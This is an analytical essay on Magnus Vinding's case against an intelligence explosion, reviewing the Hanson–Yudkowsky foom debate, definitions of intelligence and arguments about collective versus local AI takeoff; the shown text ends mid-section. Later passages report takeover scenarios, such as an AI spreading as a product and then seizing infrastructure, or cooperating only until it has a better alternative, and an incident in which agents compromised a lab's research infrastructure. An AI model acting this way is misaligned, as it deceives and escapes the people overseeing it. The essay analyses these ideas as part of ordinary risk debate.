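# Magnus Vinding's "Reflections on Intelligence" and the Case Against an Intelligence Explosion

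## The intelligence explosion, the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and Vinding's book

The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that AI able to improve AI would start a feedback loop that quickly led to capabilities far beyond those of humans. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and it has since become one of the main reasons people give for worrying about advanced AI. Magnus Vinding argues against the hypothesis in his short book *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016, revised 2024) and in several related essays.

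Vinding writes about ethics and is mainly concerned with how to reduce suffering. In 2020 he co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, whose mission, according to Sentientism's *Magnus Vinding*, covers all sentient beings.

In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding agrees with people who want to halt AI development that there is "a massive moral urgency" in avoiding horrific outcomes under AI control, though he thinks outcomes under human control could be just as bad. He disputes one scenario for how AI will develop, in which a single system improves itself and suddenly surpasses everyone else. In *Effective altruism and common sense*, he accepts that effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) are right to focus heavily on AI, but objects that they have put too little effort into asking whether this scenario is plausible. He blames this partly on the philosopher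 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares humanity to children playing with a bomb.

### The argument, premise by premise

Good was a statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

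Vinding mostly works with a later version of Good's argument. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from the book, he quotes a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers on AI risk. Their version assumes less than Good's, since the AI only has to be better than people at designing AI, not at everything else. They also argue that an AI may try to improve itself whatever its makers built it to do, because self-improvement is an "instrumental goal", meaning one worth pursuing for the sake of almost any other goal. An AI that improves itself then "improves the intelligence that does the improving".

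Spelled out, the argument needs six premises:

1. People will build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI.
2. That AI can design a still better designer, which can do the same in turn.
3. The AI, or whoever runs it, will use the ability in this way.
4. Each round of improvement makes enough further improvement possible that the gains do not dwindle.
5. No bottleneck outside the design work, such as chip production or energy, holds the loop back.
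6. The gains stay inside the system or project that makes them.

The first five premises lead to an intelligence explosion. The sixth is needed only for a local takeoff, or "foom", in which one AI system or project becomes more capable very quickly and leaves the rest of the world behind. Good states the first two premises more or less outright, and Muehlhauser and Salamon add the third. Good assumes premises 4 and 5 without stating them when he says an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

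Premise 4 matters more than it seems to, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose a first redesign yields one unit of improvement, and every gain allows a further gain *k* times its size. The total after many rounds is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. With *k* at 0.5 the total never passes 2, and with *k* at 0.9 it never passes 10. It grows without limit only when *k* is 1 or more. But all of these cases are recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Showing that AI can improve AI therefore does not show that there will be an intelligence explosion. Even a high *k* gives a sudden takeoff only if the rounds are short, and how short they can be depends on premise 5.

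### Three questions that people often merge

In the essay *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding complains that people jump from an answer about whether AI will surpass humans to answers about how fast it will happen and whether one system or many will do it. He points out that AI could come to dominate the world very gradually, over many decades or even hundreds of years. If the rise is fast, it might still look like "an entire economy of machines that grow fast together". This would be a collective takeoff, a fast rise in capability spread over many AI systems that trade and share knowledge.

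The separation matters when judging what an objection achieves. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. The dangers they list include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies. Their claim about speed does not depend on premise 6, so refuting a local takeoff does not refute it. Vinding therefore needs separate arguments against a single winner and against explosive speed.

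In *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, Vinding puts Good, Bostrom, Salamon and Eliezer Yudkowsky among those who expect explosive growth once machines surpass enough human cognitive abilities. He places the software engineer Ramez Naam and the AI researcher François Chollet, among others, at the other end. Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler fit neither group. Like Vinding, they think progress in AI will spread across many systems, but they also think it will probably bring explosively fast growth.

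### The 2008 debate

Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky is a writer and researcher who helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In late 2008 the two argued about foom in a long series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they then shared. They later collected the posts and the transcript of their in-person debate in 2011 in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Both agreed that machines would one day surpass people and that the change could be fast. They disagreed on the third question, and so above all on premise 6.

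Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 with a post about companies that make tools. These companies also use tools, so better tools of one kind can help make better tools of another, which help improve the first. Occasionally a set of tools meets favourable conditions and improves very quickly. Hanson wrote that these bursts usually fade, and that by his count no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked readers to imagine a firm, UberTool, that tells investors it will keep its best tools to itself, use them only to improve its own tools, and emerge when it is ready to take over the world. Few investors would believe it. Hanson challenged Yudkowsky to explain why an AI project deserved more credence than UberTool.

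Yudkowsky answered that no earlier tool had redesigned the intelligence that does the inventing. Writing, science and computers made people more productive, but the human brain kept the same basic design. An AI that rewrites its own program would be the first tool to change that. He thought the resulting self-improvement would be unlikely to settle at a comfortable human pace. Either the improvements would fail to produce further improvements and the process would fizzle out, or they would build on one another and set off runaway growth.

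Yudkowsky cited evolution as evidence that an intelligence explosion would not fizzle out. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Natural selection produced the difference in a few million years, with no sign that each further step was becoming drastically harder, and the practical result was civilisation. He took this as a hint that modest improvements in cognition can bring enormous returns, and that a few deep insights might carry a project across the threshold. A team that crossed it slightly before its rivals could then get too far ahead for them to catch up. He did not expect rivals to gain much by borrowing, since parts of one AI might be useless inside another with a different design.

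Drawing on the economics of innovation, Hanson thought that most progress comes from a very large number of small improvements, and rarely from a single grand insight. He expected a capable AI system to likewise need a vast stock of particular knowledge and methods, most of which no one project would discover. Projects that share and trade their parts should then beat projects that try to make everything alone, for the same reason that no country gets rich by refusing to trade. He thought history supported this view. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster than before, and the gains from industry spread more readily beyond the people who started it than the gains from farming had.

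They also disagreed about method, which may have been the deepest part of the dispute. Hanson wanted to use concepts that economists had already tested on data about growth and innovation. He distrusted new ones such as "optimization power", which nobody had tested. Yudkowsky replied that the economists' data all came from a world in which human brains did the thinking and stayed the same, so it could not show what happens when the thinker itself changes. Both had a point, but both had very little evidence. Yudkowsky relied heavily on one evolutionary transition, and Hanson on three economic ones.

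Yudkowsky tried to make the question more rigorous in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report that the debate volume reprints. He identified the key quantity as the return on cognitive reinvestment. A project can use computing power and algorithms for cognitive work that produces faster computers or better algorithms, which it can then use for more cognitive work. The return is how much this work produces per unit put in. It corresponds to *k* in the toy calculation above, except that in reality it may change as the system improves. He examined several bodies of evidence, including the growth of hominid brains, Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and the progress of chess programs. He then proposed that each side write down its return curves formally, so that anyone could check which were already inconsistent with the historical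 evidence. He listed much of the question as open. He thus treated premise 4 as an empirical question, whereas Good had used the word "unquestionably".

Vinding sides with Hanson on the question of one system or many, calling distributed growth "considerably more likely". He does not share Hanson's expectation that the world economy will grow explosively.

### The book and the essays around it

Vinding self-published *Reflections on Intelligence* as an ebook in August 2016, followed by a paperback in May 2017 and a revised ebook in September 2024. He complained on the back of the paperback that people who discuss the perils and promises of AI generally leave the question of what intelligence is "unanswered, even unasked".

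Vinding starts the book by arguing that what matters for the future is the ability to achieve goals, which involves much more than what one mind can do by thinking. Sotala (2017), in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, sets out the rest of the argument. People achieve their goals with tools in a very broad sense: specialised processes in the brain, hands and vocal cords, physical devices, inherited ideas, and an economy in which nobody could make even a pencil alone. In a passage that Sotala quotes from the first edition, Vinding compares a tribe of thirty humans with a tribe of thirty chimpanzees and says that they "rule the Earth about equally little". Human power comes from millions of people pooling what they have learned over generations. An AI that surpasses one person is therefore still far from surpassing humanity, and its easiest way to become more capable may be to trade with human society.

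In the excerpt on machines that improve machines, Vinding applies this to the feedback loop. People already use their best technology to build the next generation of it, he writes, and the result has been continued growth and no explosion. He doubts that human software engineers are the main bottleneck to better machines. Even if they were, and a million times as many agents suddenly began working on software, hardware production and energy would soon become the limit. For him, then, asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking "can the economy explode?"

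Vinding is mainly disputing premises 5 and 6 here. He can grant most of the first three, since he expects machines to keep overtaking people at one cognitive task after another. He makes one exception, in an excerpt titled *Consciousness: Orthogonal or Crucial?* Bostrom had defined superintelligence as outperforming the best human brains in practically every field, and had left open whether such a system would be conscious. Vinding replies that wisdom includes ethical judgement about suffering, and science includes the study of experience, so a system without consciousness would fail in both. This may be a fair objection to Bostrom's definition, but it does little to rule out a loop of self-improvement, because a machine can design a better chip without knowing what pain feels like.

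The main essays that belong with the book are these:

- July 2017: *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, Vinding's reply to an exchange between the researchers Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, in which he says that there is no "special intelligence thing", only "tools all the way down".
- December 2017, with updates until November 2023: *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List*.
- 2018: *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a paragraph-by-paragraph critique of an essay by Gloor, in which Vinding still grants that AI "undoubtedly poses many serious risks".
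- June 2020: *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, against the idea that AI will stand to people as people stand to chimpanzees.
- August 2020: *When Machines Improve Machines*, the book excerpt. The text now online cites essays from 2021 and 2022, so it is not the wording of the first edition.
- 2021: *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, on Vinding's doubts about economic growth and computer hardware.
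- 2022: *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, his most schematic statement of the disagreement.

Vinding began the reading list by complaining that believers in a sudden takeoff had widely publicised, full-length books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, while the sceptics seemed to have none. He thought this was because people who doubt the scenario write their books about whatever they consider more important, and write only an essay or a few blog posts about this one. His own book had come out sixteen months earlier, but it was short and self-published, so it hardly filled the gap. Nearly forty of the entries are by Hanson. Vinding does not vouch for everything on the list, and he says that the psychologist Steven Pinker has made some bad arguments that make scepticism about foom look ignorant. He also warns that some of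 the writers listed don't rule out a sudden takeoff but consider other scenarios more likely.

Few people have responded to Vinding by name. Sotala, a researcher who also summarised the 2008 debate for the debate volume, wrote the main published review of the book. He found the argument familiar from Hanson and the engineer J. Storrs Hall but thought nobody had yet put it so well, and he objected to part of it. The other responses are the conversation between Baumann and Gloor and some comments under Vinding's forum posts. Most published objections to views like his are replies to Hanson or to sceptics in general.

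## Two meanings of "intelligence"

Vinding's argument depends on separating two things that people call intelligence. Cognitive ability is what an individual mind or program can do by thinking. Goal-achieving ability is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals by any means, including tools and institutions. In *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* he labels them "Intelligence 1" and "Intelligence 2". For example, a brilliant prisoner in solitary confinement has great cognitive ability but very little goal-achieving ability.

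People who use the broader meaning usually take it from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. As Sotala recounts, Legg and Hutter collected 70 definitions of intelligence and found that most came down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". On the face of it, this covers anything that helps, such as money, muscles or allies. But Legg and Hutter also gave a formal version in 2007, and it is narrower. They treat an agent π as a rule that picks the next action from everything it has observed so far, and give it the score

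Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ, so simpler environments count for more. The formula treats everything except the agent's choice of actions, including its tools, as part of the environment. Two agents that choose in the same way therefore get the same score, even if one of them owns a power plant. This means the formula measures something close to cognitive ability, although its wording suggests goal-achieving ability, and a reader could easily slip from one meaning to the other.

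John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, avoided this problem by defining intelligence as only the "computational part" of the ability to achieve goals. Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, takes this phrase from an essay by Sutton, an AI researcher. In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg made a distinction much like Vinding's, between an individual's intelligence and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technology. They pointed out that human intelligence has changed little over historical time while techne has grown enormously, and concluded that machines would probably take a long time to overtake human techne.

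### Thinking as one tool among many

In the book, Vinding drops the word "intelligence" early on and asks what tools people use to achieve their goals. Sotala's five kinds of tools are cognitive, anatomical, physical, cultural and societal, so thinking is only one kind among several. The tools depend on each other; for example, a human brain that can process language also needs vocal cords to speak. In his 2018 critique of Gloor, Vinding claims that if all of humanity lost one of its distinctive tools, such as hands with fine motor control, people would be almost completely incapable. He also points out that long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neurons in the neocortex as humans but have not built a civilisation.

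Vinding had gone further in 2017, when he suggested that he might count as an "intelligence eliminativist", someone who thinks intelligence is only a collection of hacks. He compared intelligence to a country's GDP. GDP is a single number that predicts a lot, but it is the sum of countless activities, and nobody fears that it will explode once it reaches a certain level.

To show how the two abilities differ, Vinding asks what would happen if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster, and power plants would supply no more energy. He concedes that people might then improve their machines more quickly, but says that most machines and energy technology already reach 15 to 40 percent of the efficiency that physics allows. Even starting from 15 percent, efficiency could double fewer than three times.

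This shows that cognitive ability can jump while the ability to achieve goals stays the same, at least at first. It is much weaker evidence about the next ten years, the period that matters for an intelligence explosion. People with an IQ of 200 would immediately start working on new machines, and they could try more than making existing engines more efficient.

### The charge of equivocation

In *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Gloor (2016) argued that people who want to improve the future should focus on the goals of advanced AI systems. Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, went through the essay paragraph by paragraph and kept asking which kind of intelligence Gloor meant. The part of Gloor's argument that matters here has three premises and a conclusion:

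1. The most intelligent agents are the most likely to shape the future.
2. Machines can become far more intelligent than people.
3. A sufficiently intelligent machine can make itself more intelligent still, perhaps very quickly.
4. Such a machine would therefore be likely to shape the future.

Gloor supports the first premise with Legg and Hutter's definition. The premise is close to true by definition if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, because shaping the future means achieving goals, but it is open to doubt if intelligence means cognitive ability. Gloor cites the mathematician John von Neumann as someone with a far above average intellect. Vinding agrees that von Neumann was a genius, but thinks that putting him in charge would have been a poor way to take over the world, and that the brains of Putin or Trump would be better to study.

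Gloor supports the second premise by listing the advantages of machines. Signals travel millions of times faster in computer hardware than in brains, computers can fill a warehouse, and people can copy and edit software. He also imagines a scale with no upper limit that puts chimpanzees at 350, average humans at 500 and Einstein at 750. All of this is evidence about cognitive ability, and Vinding largely accepts it, since computers overtook people at arithmetic decades ago. He does not accept that machines will overtake people as easily in goal-achieving ability, because people use the machines, and better machines have so far made people more capable too.

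The third premise rests partly on Gloor's claim that greater intelligence helps an agent pursue its goals, so almost any AI has a reason to improve itself. Vinding replies that the claim is a tautology if "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals. If it means cognitive ability, the claim is about the best use of limited resources and could be false. Gloor himself mentions that large brains use a lot of energy and that natural selection often favoured other traits. Vinding takes this as evidence that stronger muscles or longer teeth have often been a better use of resources than greater cognitive ability.

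Each premise is plausible under one meaning of "intelligence", but neither meaning makes all of them plausible. Vinding compares this to a "motte and bailey", in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged and then returns to a bolder one. He finds a similar problem in a survey that Gloor cites, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. The survey defined human-level AI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Vinding objects that the list of professions changes as machines take over jobs, and that doing most of them is different from having nearly every human cognitive ability.

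Gloor could repair the argument by using "intelligence" for cognitive ability throughout and adding the premise that a machine far ahead of people in cognitive ability would gain enough goal-achieving ability to overpower them. Vinding has shown that the argument needs this premise, but he hasn't shown that the premise is false, and he couldn't do so just by analysing what a word means. He thinks Gloor's reasoning gives no grounds for believing there is more than, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI will improve itself until it can overpower civilisation.

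Gloor does not seem to have published a reply to the critique. He last updated his essay in August 2019, eleven months after the critique came out, and kept his definition of intelligence. But he had already defended something like the missing premise in an exchange included in Baumann's *Tool use and intelligence*. Gloor says there that cognitive ability matters little where tools are scarce, since a lion would eat Einstein, and a great deal where they are plentiful. He thinks a superintelligence in the Stone Age would probably run out of electricity before it achieved anything. One that appeared today would have more tools within reach, and one that appeared in a hundred years might have more still. Gloor therefore expects a quick takeover to become more likely as technology advances.

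Vinding gives three reasons to expect the opposite. In a more advanced society, everyone else is more capable too, an AI has more technology to master before it can take over, and people know more about the risks. Gloor had anticipated part of this with the example of poker, where the best players have a smaller edge than they used to because everyone can now train with good software. But he argued that poker is a narrow game that people have nearly worked out, unlike gaining influence in the world. Neither had a way to measure which effect is stronger.

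### Humans and chimpanzees

People who worry about superintelligence often compare humans with chimpanzees. Humans have larger brains, and they now decide what happens to chimpanzees. They argue that AI another step up in intelligence would leave humans in the chimpanzees' position.

Vinding thinks this gets the history wrong. He repeats the book's point that humans owe their power to pooled knowledge, and adds that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. Humans differ mainly in that they can learn language, learn readily from one another and cooperate closely within their group.

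He then argues that the most important steps, which he calls "zero-to-one" differences, can happen only once. Humans went from no symbolic language to one in which they can do physics, and from no cumulative technology to improving their tools in every generation. A future AI could predict the motion of the planets a little more accurately, but it could not repeat the step from no physics to some physics. Vinding adds that most of this happened long after the human and chimpanzee lines split. Early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn science as people today, but they lacked a culture that could teach it to them.

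But this doesn't explain why chimpanzees never built such a culture. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued from evolution that a modest change in the brain had an enormous practical effect. The effect came through culture, as Vinding says, but it still needed the change in the brain. In the exchange with Baumann, Gloor makes this point against Vinding by name, arguing that even a society that did everything it could to produce highly capable chimpanzees would have little success. A fairly small difference in cognitive ability seems to have determined which species could accumulate knowledge at all.

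Yudkowsky used the analogy against François Chollet in 2017. The LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, which is not a reply to Vinding, tests it on other species to get more than one case. Lions and leopards live alongside chimpanzees and quite often kill them, though they are presumably less clever, so cleverer animals do not generally dominate the others. Humans seem to have crossed some threshold that chimpanzees did not, and the post leaves open whether AI will cross another.

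Commenters on the post suggested that AI might cross such a threshold because it could copy itself in minutes and would not lose its expertise to old age, whereas training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years. Another commenter argued, much like Vinding, that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, so AI could only accumulate it faster. Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, commented on Sotala's essay that the lone human in the wilderness is the wrong comparison, because an AI would start with all the knowledge humanity has written down. Kosoy also doubted that a large society is as formidable as its size suggests, because its members spend so much effort communicating and coordinating.

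I. J. Good's conclusion does not depend on a second zero-to-one step. Every human society has language and cumulative technology, the two steps Vinding considers unrepeatable, yet a few industrial countries conquered much of the world in the nineteenth century. Their people did not have better brains, which fits Vinding's view that power comes from tools and institutions. But the societies they conquered had taken both steps long before, and were not protected by having done so.

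Gloor raised another objection in the same exchange, which began with the statement that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. Baumann answered that the advantage comes from weapons and other tools, which benefit humans because earlier humans designed them for humans. Gloor asked whether lions could then make people's lives miserable in a world full of "lion-tailored tools". Baumann said that this was physically possible, but that nobody would have a reason to build such tools. In his 2017 response, Vinding agreed that lions could well do this. If they had somehow had powerful armour in the distant past, he wrote, they might have killed humans in large numbers.

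Armour is a convenient example because it works whether or not the wearer understands it. Most of the tools that make people powerful today are useless to anyone who can't read instructions or work out what has gone wrong. Vinding also replied that cognitive ability has many dimensions, so a mathematical genius with poor social skills needs different tools from someone with the opposite profile. That is true of people, but a lion would still be unable to use most of these tools.

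### The chess example

Vinding uses chess to question scales like Gloor's, which put all humans close together and leave a vast space above them. The Elo system gives chess players ratings that predict their results against each other. Vinding puts novices at about 800 and experts at 2000 to 2199, and gives the highest human rating as Magnus Carlsen's 2882. He cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated around 3600. The best human would then be about 700 points below perfection and more than 2000 points above a novice. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997, and by then they had about a million times as much computing power.

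A gap of 700 points sounds small next to 2000, but it has drastic consequences. With a rating gap of *D* points, the Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. For the gap between 2882 and 3600, *D* is 718 and E is about 0.016. In a hundred games against a perfect player, Carlsen could expect something like three draws and ninety-seven losses. Vinding gives nearly the same figure himself, about 1.5 percent, but does not say what it would mean in a conflict. By the same formula, an expert with a rating of 2100 would score about 1 percent against Carlsen, and nobody would call that a close match.

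So the example is good evidence for Vinding's claim that the range of human skill can be wide and that a machine may need many years to cross it. But it undermines his claim that people at the top of the range are safe from something slightly above them, because the best human would almost always lose to it.

Chess also has a ceiling because its rules are fixed and strong players can often force a draw. In a 100-game match in 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, a difference of only about 100 Elo points. Vinding cites the match as evidence against sudden leaps, and adds that AlphaZero's 24 hours of practice came after decades of work on hardware and algorithms. But designing computer chips or AI systems has no known ceiling just above the human level. Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game, but still finds it plausible that people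 are close to the maximum at many other things, especially dealing with other humans. He gives no measurements to support this.

### Can a many-sided concept still be useful?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in a 2023 essay, *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned the Bitter Lesson*, that it makes sense to talk about an intelligence explosion even if intelligence is a bundle of different abilities. He compared intelligence to strength. There are many kinds of strength, but people who are strong in one way tend to be strong in others, so the word is useful even though it doesn't refer to a single underlying thing. He argued that the same is true of intelligence, and that talk of an intelligence explosion requires nothing more.

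Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, come closer to Vinding's view. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, a definition that falls somewhere between his two meanings. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, so one scoring model might give an AI a 3.56 and an equally reasonable one might give a very different result. They also point out that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence needs a single quantity on its vertical axis, and that without one "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially".

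The disagreement is largely about whether different cognitive abilities rise and fall together in AI, as they tend to in people. Alexander's argument depends on this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman skill at some tasks and odd failures at others, so a test that is informative about people may be much less so about machines. Vinding likewise expects machines to overtake people one task at a time. He was less cautious about which tasks would take longest, and in 2018 he named meaningful conversation and learning from a few examples as things computers still could not do, though language models now do both.

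I think Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that there is no single true scale of intelligence, but the hypothesis doesn't need one. The feedback loop requires only that AI get better at designing AI, and people can measure that directly, for example by how much computing power a new system needs to match an old one. Vinding's comparison with GDP weakens his case here, because economists have to choose how to weight the goods in GDP, yet nobody concludes that economic growth is an illusion or could never speed up. One of Alexander's readers raised a better objection, that Alexander had established only that intelligence could increase, and that an explosion was a further claim. Another reader, who had worked in drug development, recalled that new drugs became harder to find even as the techniques improved. Gains in intelligence might dwindle in the same way, even if intelligence were a single,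 perfectly measurable ability.

The objection to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in the chapter *Consciousness* is also about which abilities count as intelligence. Vinding bases this objection on the claim that a system with no experiences would have no idea what the word "suffering" refers to. Even if he is right, such a system could still surpass people in the fields that bring power. It might predict what people will do to avoid pain very accurately, which would be enough to manipulate them.

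The distinction between the two abilities matters more for some goals than for others. In mathematics they nearly coincide, since finding a proof takes little besides thought and computing power, and a computer can check the result. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?". They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Vinding could fairly reply that the agents relied on data centres and on centuries of human mathematics. But once they had those, more thinking was enough to reach the goal. It isn't enough to build a power plant, which also takes physical construction work. AI research is in between, since much of it consists of writing code, but testing a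 new idea can take thousands of chips.

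## Could one AI system outgrow everyone else?

Vinding thinks a local takeoff is extremely unlikely, because no single system has more than a small part of what it takes to build better machines. He argues that physical work would soon limit the pace of progress if thinking became much faster, and that much of the knowledge production needs exists only in people's habits.

### Self-improvement without runaway growth

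Vinding argues that self-improvement need not lead to an explosion, using an example from Ramez Naam, who pointed out in 2010 that Intel already improves itself. Its engineers use computers to design its next microprocessors, and faster chips give them faster computers, which run more detailed simulations and take over more of the design work. But Intel's growth slowed as it got bigger, as Google's did, and Naam thought this was typical of large technology companies. Vinding adds that even these companies are a tiny part of the world economy and depend on it entirely.

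The example shows that a feedback loop can run for decades without an explosion, but it is weaker as a forecast. Intel's revenue depends on how many chips people want to buy, so slower revenue growth doesn't mean chips became harder to improve. Human engineers also did much of the design work throughout, and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the loop would behave differently once the designer itself improved.

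In his critique of Gloor, Vinding answers that cognitive abilities have been improving cognitive abilities for hundreds of thousands of years, because people chose clever mates. But each round took a human generation, whereas an AI company can train several new models in a year.

Naam (2026) has since tried to estimate how strong the loop is in AI, and concluded in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure corresponds to *k* in the toy calculation, *k* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and one unit of improvement leads to at most 1.25 units in total. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

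### The work that faster thinking leaves over

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 are thinking and 20 are other work, such as running experiments and waiting for parts. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, it takes 0.08 days, and the whole project takes 20.08 days. It is about five times faster. In general, if thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of

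S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Even infinitely fast thinking can't raise S above 1/(1 − *p*), which is 5 when *p* is 0.8. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

Vinding doesn't use the formula, but one of his guesses implies an upper limit for *p*. He asks how much sooner AlphaZero's hardware would have been ready if a team of sped-up digital minds had worked on it. People would still have had to dig up, transport and assemble the materials, and he thinks the work would have gone "hardly anywhere close to twice as fast". By the formula, thinking must have taken up less than half the time. He also points out that computers often run simulations at full capacity while researchers sleep, so researchers who never slept would save little time. The chips that ran the extra minds could have run more simulations instead.

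But the calculation assumes the other 20 days stay the same, and a company with almost unlimited thinking would try to shorten them. It could run experiments side by side, automate some of the physical work, or learn more from each experiment. If it cut the 20 days to 5, the project would run almost twenty times faster than before.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives small examples of this. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had got stuck. Coding agents became so good at troubleshooting that attendance fell, and one team stopped holding them. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models for security reasons, and the following week their share of the computing power for one kind of training fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers moved work to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. This shows that the chips stayed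 in use, but not that the replacement work was equally useful.

Physical delays can also rule out infinite growth in a finite time, but still allow a very fast takeoff. Suppose each round of improvement doubles an AI's capability, the first round takes six months, and every later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into a single year. The philosopher Toby Ord studied such cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time per round rapidly approaches zero. A manufacturing step with a minimum duration would prevent this. But if every round took a month and still doubled the AI's capability, a year would multiply it by 4,096.

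### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down. Sotala quotes a passage from the book in which Vinding gives the examples of turning the right knobs on an oil rig and reading other people's faces. Vinding says that nobody could deduce most of this knowledge from a few simple principles. A system has to learn it by trial and error, so to expand the economy, an AI must work with the people and organisations that already have it.

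Sotala replied in 2017 that this argument was compelling, but less so than it would have been a few years earlier. He said tacit knowledge is basically pattern recognition, which AI was quickly getting better at. Computers already outperformed people at recognising faces. DeepMind's software had improved the power efficiency of Google's data centres by 15 percent, even though engineers had already optimised them heavily.

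At that time a program needed about 10 million labelled examples to match people at a task. Sotala expected companies to collect the data anyway, because each success would make it profitable to install more sensors. He also expected companies to reorganise their work around AI, making some of the old know-how obsolete. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, an algorithm already arranged the goods in an order that made little sense to people and told workers where to go. Sotala saw no obvious reason why much of the tacit knowledge needed to run an economy would still exist only in people's heads when AI reached the human level.

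Sotala has been largely right about work done on computers. The questions OpenAI's researchers used to ask in office hours were probably often about things that experienced colleagues know but nobody has put in a manual. Learning the work on an oil rig is harder, because someone has to install the sensors and let the AI try things out, and thousands of companies would have to agree to this. Sotala's reply therefore does more to make a collective takeoff plausible than to show how one isolated system could get ahead of everyone.

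### A takeoff by many systems

Sotala himself arrives at a collective takeoff, drawing partly on J. Storrs Hall. Hall argued that while one AI is improving its own software, the rest of the economy is improving software too, so the AI should specialise in what it does best and buy everything else. This is close to Hanson's argument from 2008. Hall still thought AIs could take off together once enough of them were networked.

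The reason is speed. Sotala imagines a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person and wants to hire someone for a task. To that mind, another digital mind would seem to take an hour and a human a month and a half. The AIs would soon give nearly all mental work to each other, though they might still order manufactured goods from people. In Hall's scenario, the AI economy grows from the equivalent of 30,000 humans to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. He thought people could not oversee such a community in real time, because a "cultural revolution" could sweep through it in minutes.

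In this scenario, trade beats isolation, as Vinding claims, but the outcome could still be bad for people. Trade gives AIs a reason to keep people around only as long as people sell something that AIs can't get more cheaply elsewhere. In a comment on Sotala's essay, Kosoy warned that an AI might cooperate only until it had prepared a better alternative. Other commenters were more hopeful. One thought the slowness of manufacturing and transport might stretch a takeoff over several decades. Another suggested that a network of AIs would already have made the easy improvements, so a newcomer could not get far ahead by making them.

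Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, also considers a gradual and widely shared takeoff more likely. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), he called Hall's argument one of the more convincing ones against foom. But he thought AI could still escape human control. An AI might spread as a useful product that many people want to install, and later use its copies to take control of infrastructure. Tomasik thought even a human-level AI might manage this, and wrote that "No 'foom' is required". His essay predates Vinding's book, so it is an objection to the general view, not a reply to Vinding.

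A minor loss of control has already happened without a takeoff, and the agents involved were nowhere near outgrowing the world economy. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service used for training.

### AI research in 2026

In his 2018 critique, Vinding asked why anyone should expect AI to speed up its own development when computers had long helped improve computers and growth was, if anything, slowing slightly. AI companies have now begun publishing figures relevant to this question.

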